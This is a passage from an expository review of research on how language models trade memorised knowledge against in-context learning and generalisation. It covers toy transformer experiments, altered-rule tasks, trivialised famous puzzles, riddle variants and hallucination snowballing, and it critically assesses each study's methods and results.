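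This sharing helps in-context learning to appear at all. A model trained only on data that required it learned very slowly, but learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a finished model of the other kind. They summarise the interaction in a toy formula:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × A × D

E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ the error of the mixed strategy. A and D measure the size of the parts that only one of the two strategies uses, so the last term penalises keeping both. The first term vanishes if E₂ reaches zero, but μ × E₂ remains if only E₁ does. The model learns in-context learning faster and relies on it at first, but eventually switches to the mixed strategy because of μ.

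The formula predicts that in-context learning should last if μ, its slight disadvantage relative to the competing strategy, is zero. The researchers tested this by putting the same drawing in the context and the query, instead of two different drawings of one character. In-context learning then persisted, and in a larger 12-layer model it showed no sign of declining.

That result is a reason to doubt that large language models will lose in-context learning in the same way. A name is usually spelled the same way throughout a document, so an exact match is easy to find. Language also has many rare words and a skewed frequency distribution, and both delay the fading.

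The two kinds of learning are also less distinct in language. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) notes that a transformer's initial representation of every word comes from its weights. It therefore proposes a stricter test of in-context learning, which replaces some of these representations with random ones and checks whether the model can still do the task.

One experiment found this competition in a released model. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1 (1.8 billion weights) to answer eight questions about where people live, such as "Where does Kaitlyn live?" (answer "Kingston"). They then told both the original and fine-tuned models that the person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked again. The original model always answered "Kjheergg", but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorised city. Even when it did not, it gave the memorised city a higher probability than the original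 model did.

A few examples were therefore enough to create some memory bias. This agrees with the evidence from altered passages that much of T5's bias came from fine-tuning. The result does not show that in-context learning fades during ordinary pre-training. Post-training on other data can also reduce memorised answers, as it did in Qwen3.

### Rules from weights and examples from context

Relying on weights would harm generalisation most clearly if weights held only isolated examples. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* using partial exposure, a method that leaves out one combination of two features.

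Suppose a blue circle and a blue square both have label 1, and a red square has label 2. The model must then label a red circle. The simplest rule that fits the examples is to label by colour, which gives label 2. A model that compares whole examples has no clear answer, because the red circle shares its shape with the blue circle and its colour with the red square. It should choose each label about half the time.

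The researchers used strings of numbers in place of shapes and colours. To test learning from weights, they trained a small transformer on the three known combinations, with irrelevant examples in the context. To test learning from context, they first trained a model to pick up arbitrary new labels from its prompt, then put the three combinations in the prompt. The model that learned from its weights always followed the rule, while the one that learned from context split its answers evenly.

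This result contradicts the assumption that models store facts in their weights by rote and can use information flexibly only when it is in the context. When the training data contained a simple rule, the models learned it in their weights. The result may not apply to most tests of memory bias, because they use facts such as capital cities, which follow no such rule.

Training can change the tendency to compare examples in context. A small transformer trained on sequences that required a rule also used rules in context. A language model with 70 billion weights, tested on words for shapes and colours with nonsense words as labels, followed the rule part of the time. Because the model tended to go by colour anyway, the researchers measured this against a control in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. A 7-billion-weight model relied less on rules, and a 1-billion-weight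 model hardly at all.

They suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns, which only larger models learn to use. Adding layers, attention heads or classes did not have this effect in the models trained on artificial data. It remains unknown whether the language models use rules stored in their weights, because testing this would have required control over their pre-training.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same difference among recent language models. They used prompts in which copying a nearby example gave one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gave another. Of 17 models, about a third favoured the copied answer, a few favoured neither, and the rest favoured the answer based on the whole prompt. This last group also tended to be more accurate. Copying the wrong example is a mistake in how a model uses its context,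 so a method that only made the model rely more on context would not help.

### Arithmetic and capital cities

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) make the strongest claim that memorising and generalising conflict. They trained four character-level transformers of different sizes on two small tasks.

The arithmetic task covered every addition and subtraction of two digits from 0 to 9 except the four that combine 5 and 7, which left 196 expressions for training. The other task was to reproduce 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". The researchers trained each model on each task separately and then on both together.

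| Weights (arithmetic version) | Arithmetic alone: held-out answers correct | Capitals alone | Both tasks: held-out answers correct | Both tasks: all additions | Both tasks: capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 31.2% | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 98% | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 98% | 100% |

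(The 40 answers are ten attempts at each of the four held-out expressions. A score of 98% on addition means that the model got everything right except 5 + 7 and 7 + 5.)

Barron and White conclude that a small model has to find the rule because it cannot store the examples, while a larger one memorises them. The pattern remained when they trained all four models with the same regularisation, which discourages overfitting. The largest model still failed on the held-out sums after 1.5 million training steps.

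The evidence that the smallest model learned a general rule is weak. The researchers held out only one pair of digits, and when they tried numbers up to 19, the model got none of the new additions and only 4.75% of the new subtractions right. They describe its success as narrow extrapolation rather than generalisation. They also scored each model every 250 steps, on a test that included the held-out sums, and reported its best result. The smallest model reached a perfect score several times, but its reported result would look less impressive if they had chosen the checkpoint without using the held-out sums.

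The results of joint training fit Barron and White's explanation poorly. The smallest model could not learn even the ordinary sums, so its failure on the held-out ones is little evidence of whether rules and facts interfere with each other. The next model clearly lacked capacity, since it forgot some of the capitals it had learned perfectly before. According to the capacity argument, this shortage should have pushed it toward the rule, but they acknowledge that it did not.

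Model size also has to be judged relative to the amount of training data. The largest model had about 6,000 weights for every character in its arithmetic training set, and the smallest had slightly less than one. Qwen3-32B reportedly had less than one weight for every 1,000 training tokens. On this crude measure, a modern language model is much closer to the smallest of the four, so the experiment doesn't show that it is too big to learn rules.

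Barron and White cite work by Maltoni and Ferrara, who used the same software to train a model that generalised to seven-bit binary addition and multiplication. The failure on 5 + 7 is therefore probably due in large part to the small training set of 196 expressions. The experiment suggests one possible reason why large models sometimes fail on altered versions of familiar tasks, but it doesn't provide evidence that this is the actual reason.

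### Why some stored facts do not combine

Memorising can also come before generalising. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from pairs of them. For example, "Barack's wife was born in 1964" follows from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The model had to give the conclusion without writing out the steps.

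The main experiment had 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts. The model was trained on every individual fact and on some of the conclusions that follow from combining two facts. The researchers set aside 5% of the facts and used none of them in the training conclusions. They then tested the model on unseen conclusions from the other 95%, and on out-of-distribution conclusions that combined two of the set-aside facts.

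After 14,000 steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but was right on at most 9.2% of the new conclusions from familiar pairs. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right, a late generalisation that researchers call grokking. It scored zero on the set-aside facts, even after 2 million steps.

At first, the model apparently memorised each conclusion separately. With 7.2 training conclusions for each of the 38,000 facts available for combining, this required storing more than 310,000 items. Learning to combine facts requires storing at most two copies of the 40,000 basic facts, or 80,000 items. Training usually favours simpler solutions, partly through the penalty on large weights, so it favours the general method in the long run. The model switched to this method sooner when the ratio of conclusions to facts was higher, but not when it had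 more data at the same ratio.

The two copies explain the failure on the set-aside facts. In the trained model, the lower layers look up Barack's wife and the upper layers look up Michelle's year of birth. The upper layers can use only facts stored in them, and training stores a fact there only if some conclusion needs it as a second step. The set-aside facts were stored only in the lower layers, so the upper layers could not use them.

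Comparing two people's ages does not have this problem. The model can look up both ages together in the lower layers and compare them higher up, so one copy of each fact is enough. After long training, it also correctly compared set-aside facts. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between the lower and upper layers also improved out-of-distribution results for combined facts.

These failures do not involve a bias toward memorised facts, because the prompt contains no competing answer. The model has stored both facts but cannot retrieve the second when it is needed, so weakening its reliance on memory would not help. Writing out the intermediate step probably would, because "Michelle" would then be in the text and the next lookup could start from the lower layers. This study did not train models to write out that step.

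Knowledge in the weights could even be an advantage. A harder comparison task required finding the right links among thousands of facts. A small transformer trained on the facts for a long time scored 99.3%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Both models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current thinking models could do with the same prompt.

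### The contexts in which a fact appears

A model can also fail to recall a single fact because it learned the fact in too few settings. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) represented 100 facts as pairs of tokens and placed them in sequences of meaningless background text. The background came from ten templates, which could differ in their token statistics, in where they placed the fact, or in both. The model had to complete each sequence from its first half, which included the first token of a pair.

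The researchers varied how many of the ten templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping its total number of appearances roughly constant. They then tested each fact in its training templates and in the remaining ones. The remaining templates are out-of-distribution only because their combination with the fact is new, since the model has seen every fact and every template.

All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates, although they took longer when each fact had appeared in more templates. When the fact's position varied between templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two failed badly on new templates, and more training did not fix this. When the position was always the same, seeing few templates only slightly delayed success on new ones.

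The best amount of variety depended on how long the models were trained. After 3,000 steps, models did best when trained on facts that appeared in an intermediate number of templates. By 16,000 steps, the models with the most varied data had caught up. Earlier, they had made errors about as often in familiar templates as in new ones, so they had needed more training rather than better generalisation.

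To locate the problem, the researchers took parts from a model trained on varied data, froze them and trained the remaining parts on data with little variety. Either good attention patterns or good initial token representations were enough to restore the background statistics and the position of the fact. Recall of the fact recovered only when they also supplied the final matrix, which turns the model's running total into a score for each token. Supplying that matrix alone did not help.

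This failure is almost the reverse of memory bias, because the model uses its stored knowledge too little in a new setting. It is also relevant to Longpre and colleagues' training on altered passages, which both reduced memory bias and made the question-answer pairings more varied. In the small model, more varied combinations improved out-of-distribution recall even though no sources contradicted each other.

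## Familiar tasks and puzzles with changed rules

Small models trained from scratch can show how a transformer comes to rely on stored knowledge, but not whether this reliance makes large models fail on unfamiliar inputs. Familiar tasks with changed rules test this most directly, because a large model's training data contains a great many ordinary sums and many copies of the famous puzzles. However, it is hard to show that a wrong answer came from memory.

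### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models could often do, changed a rule in each, and compared scores on the original and changed versions. (This is not the Wu who co-wrote ClashEval.) They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and a version of PaLM 2. The scores are now of historical interest, but later studies have built on the design.

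One task was adding two-digit numbers. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. Adding 7 and 2 gives nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Adding 2, 6 and the carried 1 gives nine again, so the answer is 100. The method is the same in both bases except that we carry at nine instead of ten, so a model that knows the method should do about equally well in both. A model that has memorised the sum will answer 89, which is not a valid number in base nine because it contains the digit 9.

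A model could also fail because it did not understand the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easier question under the same rule. For base nine, they asked for the next whole number after a given one, such as 30 after 28. The table shows GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks when it reasoned step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
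|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program does | Lists numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Give the positions of three objects | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
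| Name a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | A new rule for one attribute | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 nearly always passed the comprehension checks, so it usually understood the rule it failed to apply. On the chess task, where guessing would score 50%, it had almost no success with the swapped pieces.

Difficulty alone cannot explain all of this. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% on sums in base eight and only 23.4% in base nine, although base nine is hardly more difficult. Base eight is common in computing, so GPT-4's training data probably contained far more of it. That extra training could simply have made GPT-4 better at base eight, so the comparison shows that familiarity matters, but not that GPT-4's wrong answers in base nine were the memorised base-ten ones.

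Two other tasks give clearer signs of interference from the usual version. When Wu and colleagues asked for code to draw a house or a penguin upside down, GPT-4 often drew it the right way up, even though it had correctly moved a test line from the top of the picture to the bottom. Flipping reduced its success rate from 93% to 44% for objects with a usual way up, and from 76% to 58% for other objects. On the logic task, the models were more often right when the correct verdict matched their own judgement of whether the conclusion was true. That judgement therefore partly influenced their verdicts, although the task was only to say whether the conclusion followed.

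Performance on the usual and changed versions also rose and fell together. As GPT-4 went from two-digit to four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base nine. On most tasks, the models that did best under the usual rule also did best under the changed one. If they had only been reciting, skill at the usual version would not have carried over to the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite. GPT-4 had learned more than a table of stored sums, unlike some of the small transformers that failed on 5 + 7.

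The compass task was an exception. GPT-4 was the best model under the usual rule and the worst with the compass turned 180 degrees, while PaLM 2 scored 84% under the usual rule and 91% with the compass turned. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models may have been trained on different data. Some plotting software, for instance, has a vertical axis that increases downward.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy rose to 88.4% in base nine and 99.9% in base eight. The gap between base ten and base nine shrank from about 60 percentage points to about 12, with no change to the weights. GPT-4 could therefore carry out the method, but stating the rule in one line was often not enough to make it do so.

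The changed tasks may still have been somewhat harder. Sums have more digits on average in base nine than in base ten. A musician naming a note in a new key might first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an objective measure of equal difficulty may not exist.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, avoided this problem by making the altered version easier than the original. They edited each of 97 well-known puzzles slightly so that the answer became obvious, and called the results unpuzzles.

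In one original puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on. Ten lockers are open at the end. In the trivialised version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. A Gemini model answered "10" to both versions.

Another puzzle involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

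They cannot. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third. The difference between the two colours that met stays the same, and the difference between either of them and the third changes by 3. So every difference keeps the same remainder when divided by 3. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two colours must both be at zero, so their difference must be zero. But the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple of 3, so none can become zero.

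The trivialised version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, so all 47 are maroon after 15 meetings, and solving the puzzle doesn't require thinking about remainders.

OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer but still used remainders. It found that the remainders did not rule out an all-maroon ending and concluded that such an ending must be possible, which does not follow. Gemini 1.5 Pro also started from remainders and gave the wrong answer.

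For 64 of the trivialised puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a version with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table shows each model's results. The middle column counts wrong answers that reproduced the original puzzle's solution almost exactly.

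| Model | Original (97 puzzles) | Trivialised (97) | Original solution reproduced | Trivialised (64) | Retold (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 40 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36 | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | – | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 20 | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 25 | 41% | 50% |
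| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 26 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 14 | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 31 | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 22 | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | – | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | – | 67% | 73% |

On the full set, every model did worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones. The gap was 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro according to the paper's text, but 13.4 and 61.9 according to its table. The thinking models o1, o3 and R1 did better than most of the others, and o3 had the smallest gap.

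Eight of the models gave full solutions, and about 82% of their wrong answers contained material from the original puzzle that did not belong in the new one. One example is based on the Linda problem from psychology. In the original, a description of Linda suggests that she is politically active, and people tend to rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller", although the first cannot be more likely than the second. In the trivialised version, the text includes the fact that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 explained the classic fallacy and wrongly chose "bank teller".

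### What the retold puzzles show

The retold puzzles test whether the models could do the reasoning that the trivial versions require. If a model solves the puzzle about football fans but fails the trivialised chameleon puzzle, something other than the logic must be causing the failure. The obvious difference is that the chameleon wording closely matches a famous puzzle with a famous solution.

All nine models in this test scored higher on the retold puzzles, by 5 to 19 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that memory bias causes large models to fail when rules change. Unlike Longpre and colleagues' training on altered passages, this test keeps the model and the logic fixed and changes only how closely the puzzles resemble memorised text.

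The effect is smaller than the gap between originals and trivialised versions might suggest. Models averaged 52% accuracy on the 64 trivialised puzzles and 62% when the same puzzles were retold in new wording, so they still got 38% of the retold puzzles wrong. Some of these errors may also come from memory, since a model could recognise the chameleon puzzle when it is retold with football fans, but others may be unrelated to memory.

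Malek and colleagues' method of selecting puzzles also favours this result. Their instructions told people writing unpuzzles to check that large models still got each one wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. For the retold versions, the researchers had a model rewrite each unpuzzle, gave the new version back to the same model and asked for another rewrite if the model failed to solve it. Even if wording had no effect beyond chance, puzzles chosen because models failed would look harder than puzzles chosen because a model succeeded.

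Models that took no part in the rewriting also improved, including GPT-4o by 19 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 8. This makes the comparison more convincing, but a version that one model can solve is probably clearer for other models too. A fairer comparison would use two versions written without consulting any model. The selection also inflates the 82% figure, because the puzzle writers looked for cases where a model reused the old solution. The study shows that models reuse old solutions and that familiar wording can cause this, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often it happens with other puzzles.

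### Riddles with disputable answers

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic riddles and logic puzzles and on 149 variants of them. The title is the paper's term for confidently repeating a memorised solution that no longer fits. The models were almost perfect on the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7% on the variants.

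In one original puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the task is to find the probability of a collision. The ants avoid each other only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise. These are two of eight equally likely combinations, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the intended answer is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

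One of the models explicitly interpreted "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", so it had detected the new wording but treated it as a mistake. This is a reasonable guess, because a random choice needs more than one option, and a person who knew the puzzle might also assume that the writer had made a slip.

Other answer keys are open to dispute. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen river is also a plausible explanation, but they counted only the official answer as correct. The graders also marked answers wrong if they were only partly correct or if the graders were unsure.

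In a well-known puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for years. The lions are the safe choice because they would have starved to death. When the puzzle was changed so that the lions had gone only three days without food, one model still chose them, on the grounds that they would be dead or extremely weak. Lions can easily survive that long, so the model's explanation changed a fact to fit the familiar answer.

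The researchers also classified the steps in the open models' reasoning, with categories such as "unsupported assumption" and "insufficient evidence". None of the categories is specific to steps recalled from the original puzzle. The study gives convincing examples of recalled solutions but no reliable measure of how many errors they account for.

### Familiar stories and familiar structures

A changed puzzle can differ from the original in its story, its logic or both. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) varied the two separately, using puzzles in which people draw conclusions from what others know.

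The best-known example is the muddy children puzzle. Each child can see the other children's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether their own is. Suppose there are two children and only one is muddy. The muddy child sees a clean forehead and knows at once that her own must be muddy. The other child sees a muddy forehead and cannot tell whether his is muddy too. In the next round, he reasons that if he were muddy, she would not have known, so he must be clean.

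When every child can see all the others, a formula gives the answer. If k children are muddy and the father has announced that at least q are, the muddy ones first know in round

k − q + 1

and the clean ones know one round later. With three muddy children and an announcement of "at least one", the muddy children know in round 3 and the clean ones in round 4. A model that recognises the type of puzzle can apply this without following what anyone knows.

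Gabay and colleagues removed the shortcut by letting each person see only a random selection of the others. No simple formula then works, so the solver has to list the possible arrangements and eliminate them round by round. These puzzles had ten people and an announced minimum of eight, which leaves 56 arrangements to start with.

The 1,400 puzzles combine both kinds of logic with three classic stories and four new ones, such as one about gymnasts who know which of the others have reached a final. The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error into a single number with a maximum of 1.

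| Model | Usual logic, classic story | Usual logic, new story | Partial view, classic story | Partial view, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing a puzzle's story made almost no difference when the usual logic still applied. These models had learned something more general than the text of the classic puzzles. Gabay and colleagues call this pattern-based reasoning, in which a model recognises a type of problem and applies the solution for that type. They treat memorisation as the extreme case, in which the model has seen that exact problem before.

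Models' scores fell sharply when the people in the puzzle could see only some of the others. Gabay and colleagues argue that the models rely on patterns, because the same step-by-step procedure solves both kinds of puzzle. But the procedure takes far more work when there is no formula, so the added difficulty could explain much of the drop.

GPT-5's results are better evidence of interference from memory. With partial views, it scored 0.34 on the classic stories and 0.56 on the new ones, although the logic was identical. The classic wording may have prompted the usual solution where it did not apply, as with the unpuzzles. GPT-5 nano scored higher on the classic stories, so familiar wording does not always hurt performance. Its scores were well below those expected from guessing "yes" or "no", probably because it often answered "I don't know", which never counted as correct.

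Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did little better than chance even on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The researchers prompted the models to answer before explaining. A model that does not reason before replying would have had to answer immediately, so these results may reflect this format more than the models' ability.

### Monty Hall in reverse

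*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, June 2026) tested eight recent models on probability problems, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the second set, with 84%. The counterintuitive problems required only elementary probability, but they may still have been harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

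A more informative test gave models famous paradoxes and disguised versions with the same mathematical structure. The models were almost perfect on nearly all the famous versions, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. Stronger models sometimes recognised the original paradox, so the true benefit of familiarity may be larger than this drop.

Retelling a puzzle had opposite effects in two studies. It lowered scores on the paradoxes, where the memorised answer was right, and raised them on the unpuzzles, where it was wrong. We would expect this if familiar wording prompts a model to recall a memorised solution whether or not it applies. A general difficulty with unusual wording could explain the lower scores on the paradoxes but not the higher scores on the unpuzzles.

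One of the problems reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. The contestant should switch, because the first choice is right only one time in three and the car is behind the remaining door the rest of the time.

In the version by Avena and colleagues, there are two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay to have it back. The host cannot tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors at random from those that hide a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. There were three equally likely starting positions:

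- The contestant had picked the valuable sheep. The host was then certain to show the ordinary one.
- The contestant had picked the car. The host had two sheep to choose from and would show the ordinary one half the time.
- The contestant had picked the ordinary sheep. The host could not have shown it, so this case drops out.

The first case is now twice as likely as the second, so the first door has the valuable sheep with probability 2/3 and the contestant should stay. Several models said to switch. This is a single problem, and a confusing one, but recalling the answer to the original puzzle would produce the same error.

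The same models were also easy to mislead with text in the prompt. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer and a justification written by another model, accuracy fell by a relative 34% on average. A wrong answer alone reduced it by 11%. So models that sometimes apply a memorised solution even when it conflicts with a problem's wording will also abandon a correct solution because of a bad argument in the prompt.

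### Misreadings, presumed slips and difficulty

A model that repeats a memorised solution may have misread the question. Changing "13" to "15" barely alters the text, and a model might treat the puzzle as the famous one without using the new number. The comprehension checks by Wu and colleagues make this unlikely for GPT-4's failures with changed rules, but the puzzle studies had no equivalent check. o1's solution to the chameleon puzzle did use the new numbers, so misreading does not explain every case. When a model does misread a puzzle, memory may be the cause. Kortukov and colleagues similarly found that models were more likely to misread documents in favour of an answer they already had.

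A more serious problem for these tests is that a changed puzzle can look like a mistake. If most people who send a model a near-copy of a famous puzzle mean the original and have copied it badly, then answering the original is often helpful and a reasonable response to the evidence. A good reply would mention the discrepancy, however, and Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the old solution without acknowledging any difference.

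One way to test whether models take the changed wording for a mistake would be to tell them it is deliberate. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues came close to this with a prompt that told models to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions and not to assume a "standard" interpretation. Accuracy rose in all five open models, by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but none exceeded 56.4%. If the instructions worked as intended, taking the wording for a mistake explains only a small part of these models' errors. The prompt also asked for step-by-step work and a final check, so the gain may have had other causes.

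Models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals even though the unpuzzles are easier, so difficulty cannot explain that drop. Difficulty is still a good explanation for much of the drop on the muddy children puzzles with partial views and on the counterintuitive probability problems.

Models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs when no memorised answer competes with the correct one. Malek and colleagues asked models to pick the negation of a logical formula and varied only the names of its parts. On the most deeply nested formulas, o3 scored 88% when the names were single letters and 62% when they were random strings of 20 characters. No model has a memorised solution for a random string, but long strings are harder to copy accurately and look unlike the logic problems in the training data. The effect is not universal, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both kinds of name. Where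 it does occur, reducing memory bias is unlikely to help.

### Simple questions in late 2026

Most of these results come from models that are no longer current. The newest model in the unpuzzle results dates from April 2025, and accuracy on the trivialised versions had already risen from 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 74.2% for o3. The Monty Hall failures are more recent, but they come from a small set of problems chosen to mislead.

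*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a broader test of questions that people find easy. It has 544 prompts in groups of four. Each group has one question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across a group, their average fell to 85.8%, with the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reaching 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues describe the drop as a gap in reliability that ordinary scores don't show.

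Occasional, unrelated mistakes would account for most of the drop. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with independent mistakes, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time. The observed average is only slightly lower, so there is little sign that particular variations cause systematic trouble for the best models.

The exam is also only indirect evidence about memorised solutions. Two of its published examples are counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them and naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign, and neither is a famous puzzle with a changed rule. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions. The best current models therefore seldom fail on simple written questions. Testing them on the 97 unpuzzles and their retold versions would show whether familiar wording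 still misleads them.

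## Wrong first answers and the false explanations that follow

A model that gives a wrong answer often goes on to explain it, and the explanation can add new mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) examined such explanations from the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and named the pattern snowballing. If memory bias causes this pattern, as the third claim states, the wrong answer must persist because of something the model memorised.

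### Three sets of yes/no questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 questions.

- **Primes:** Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The correct answer is always yes.
- **Senators:** Did any US senator from a given state attend a given university? The correct answer is always no.
- **Flights:** The prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. Does any series of flights lead from one named city to another? The correct answer is always no.

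All the questions in a set have the same correct answer, so every mistake leads to a claim that is easy to check. A model has to give factors if it denies that a number is prime, or name a senator or a route if it wrongly answers "yes".

The models nearly always answered before explaining. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of GPT-4's responses and 98.4% of ChatGPT's. The models then justified every wrong answer. The researchers extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the earlier answer in context. They counted the claim as snowballed only if the model now rejected it.

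GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. Every multiple of 745 ends in 0 or 5, so the mistake is visible without doing the multiplication. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Another question was whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, saying he had graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school. When asked separately which university Hale attended, it named only Bowdoin. Its explanation therefore contained the true fact, followed by an invented one that supported the "yes".

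| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected when asked alone | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected when asked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The paper's counts for ChatGPT on senators are 98 claims out of 153, which is 64.1%, so at least one of the printed numbers is wrong.)

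ChatGPT's factoring errors are a large exception to the averages. It accepted most of its own false factors even in a new session, so those errors look like ordinary weakness in arithmetic. GPT-4 also had real gaps in its knowledge. It wrongly said that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College, and confirmed this when asked again.

### What a single pass can settle

If a response begins with "Yes" or "No", the model must compute the answer in a single pass through its layers. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route takes more successive steps than one pass allows.

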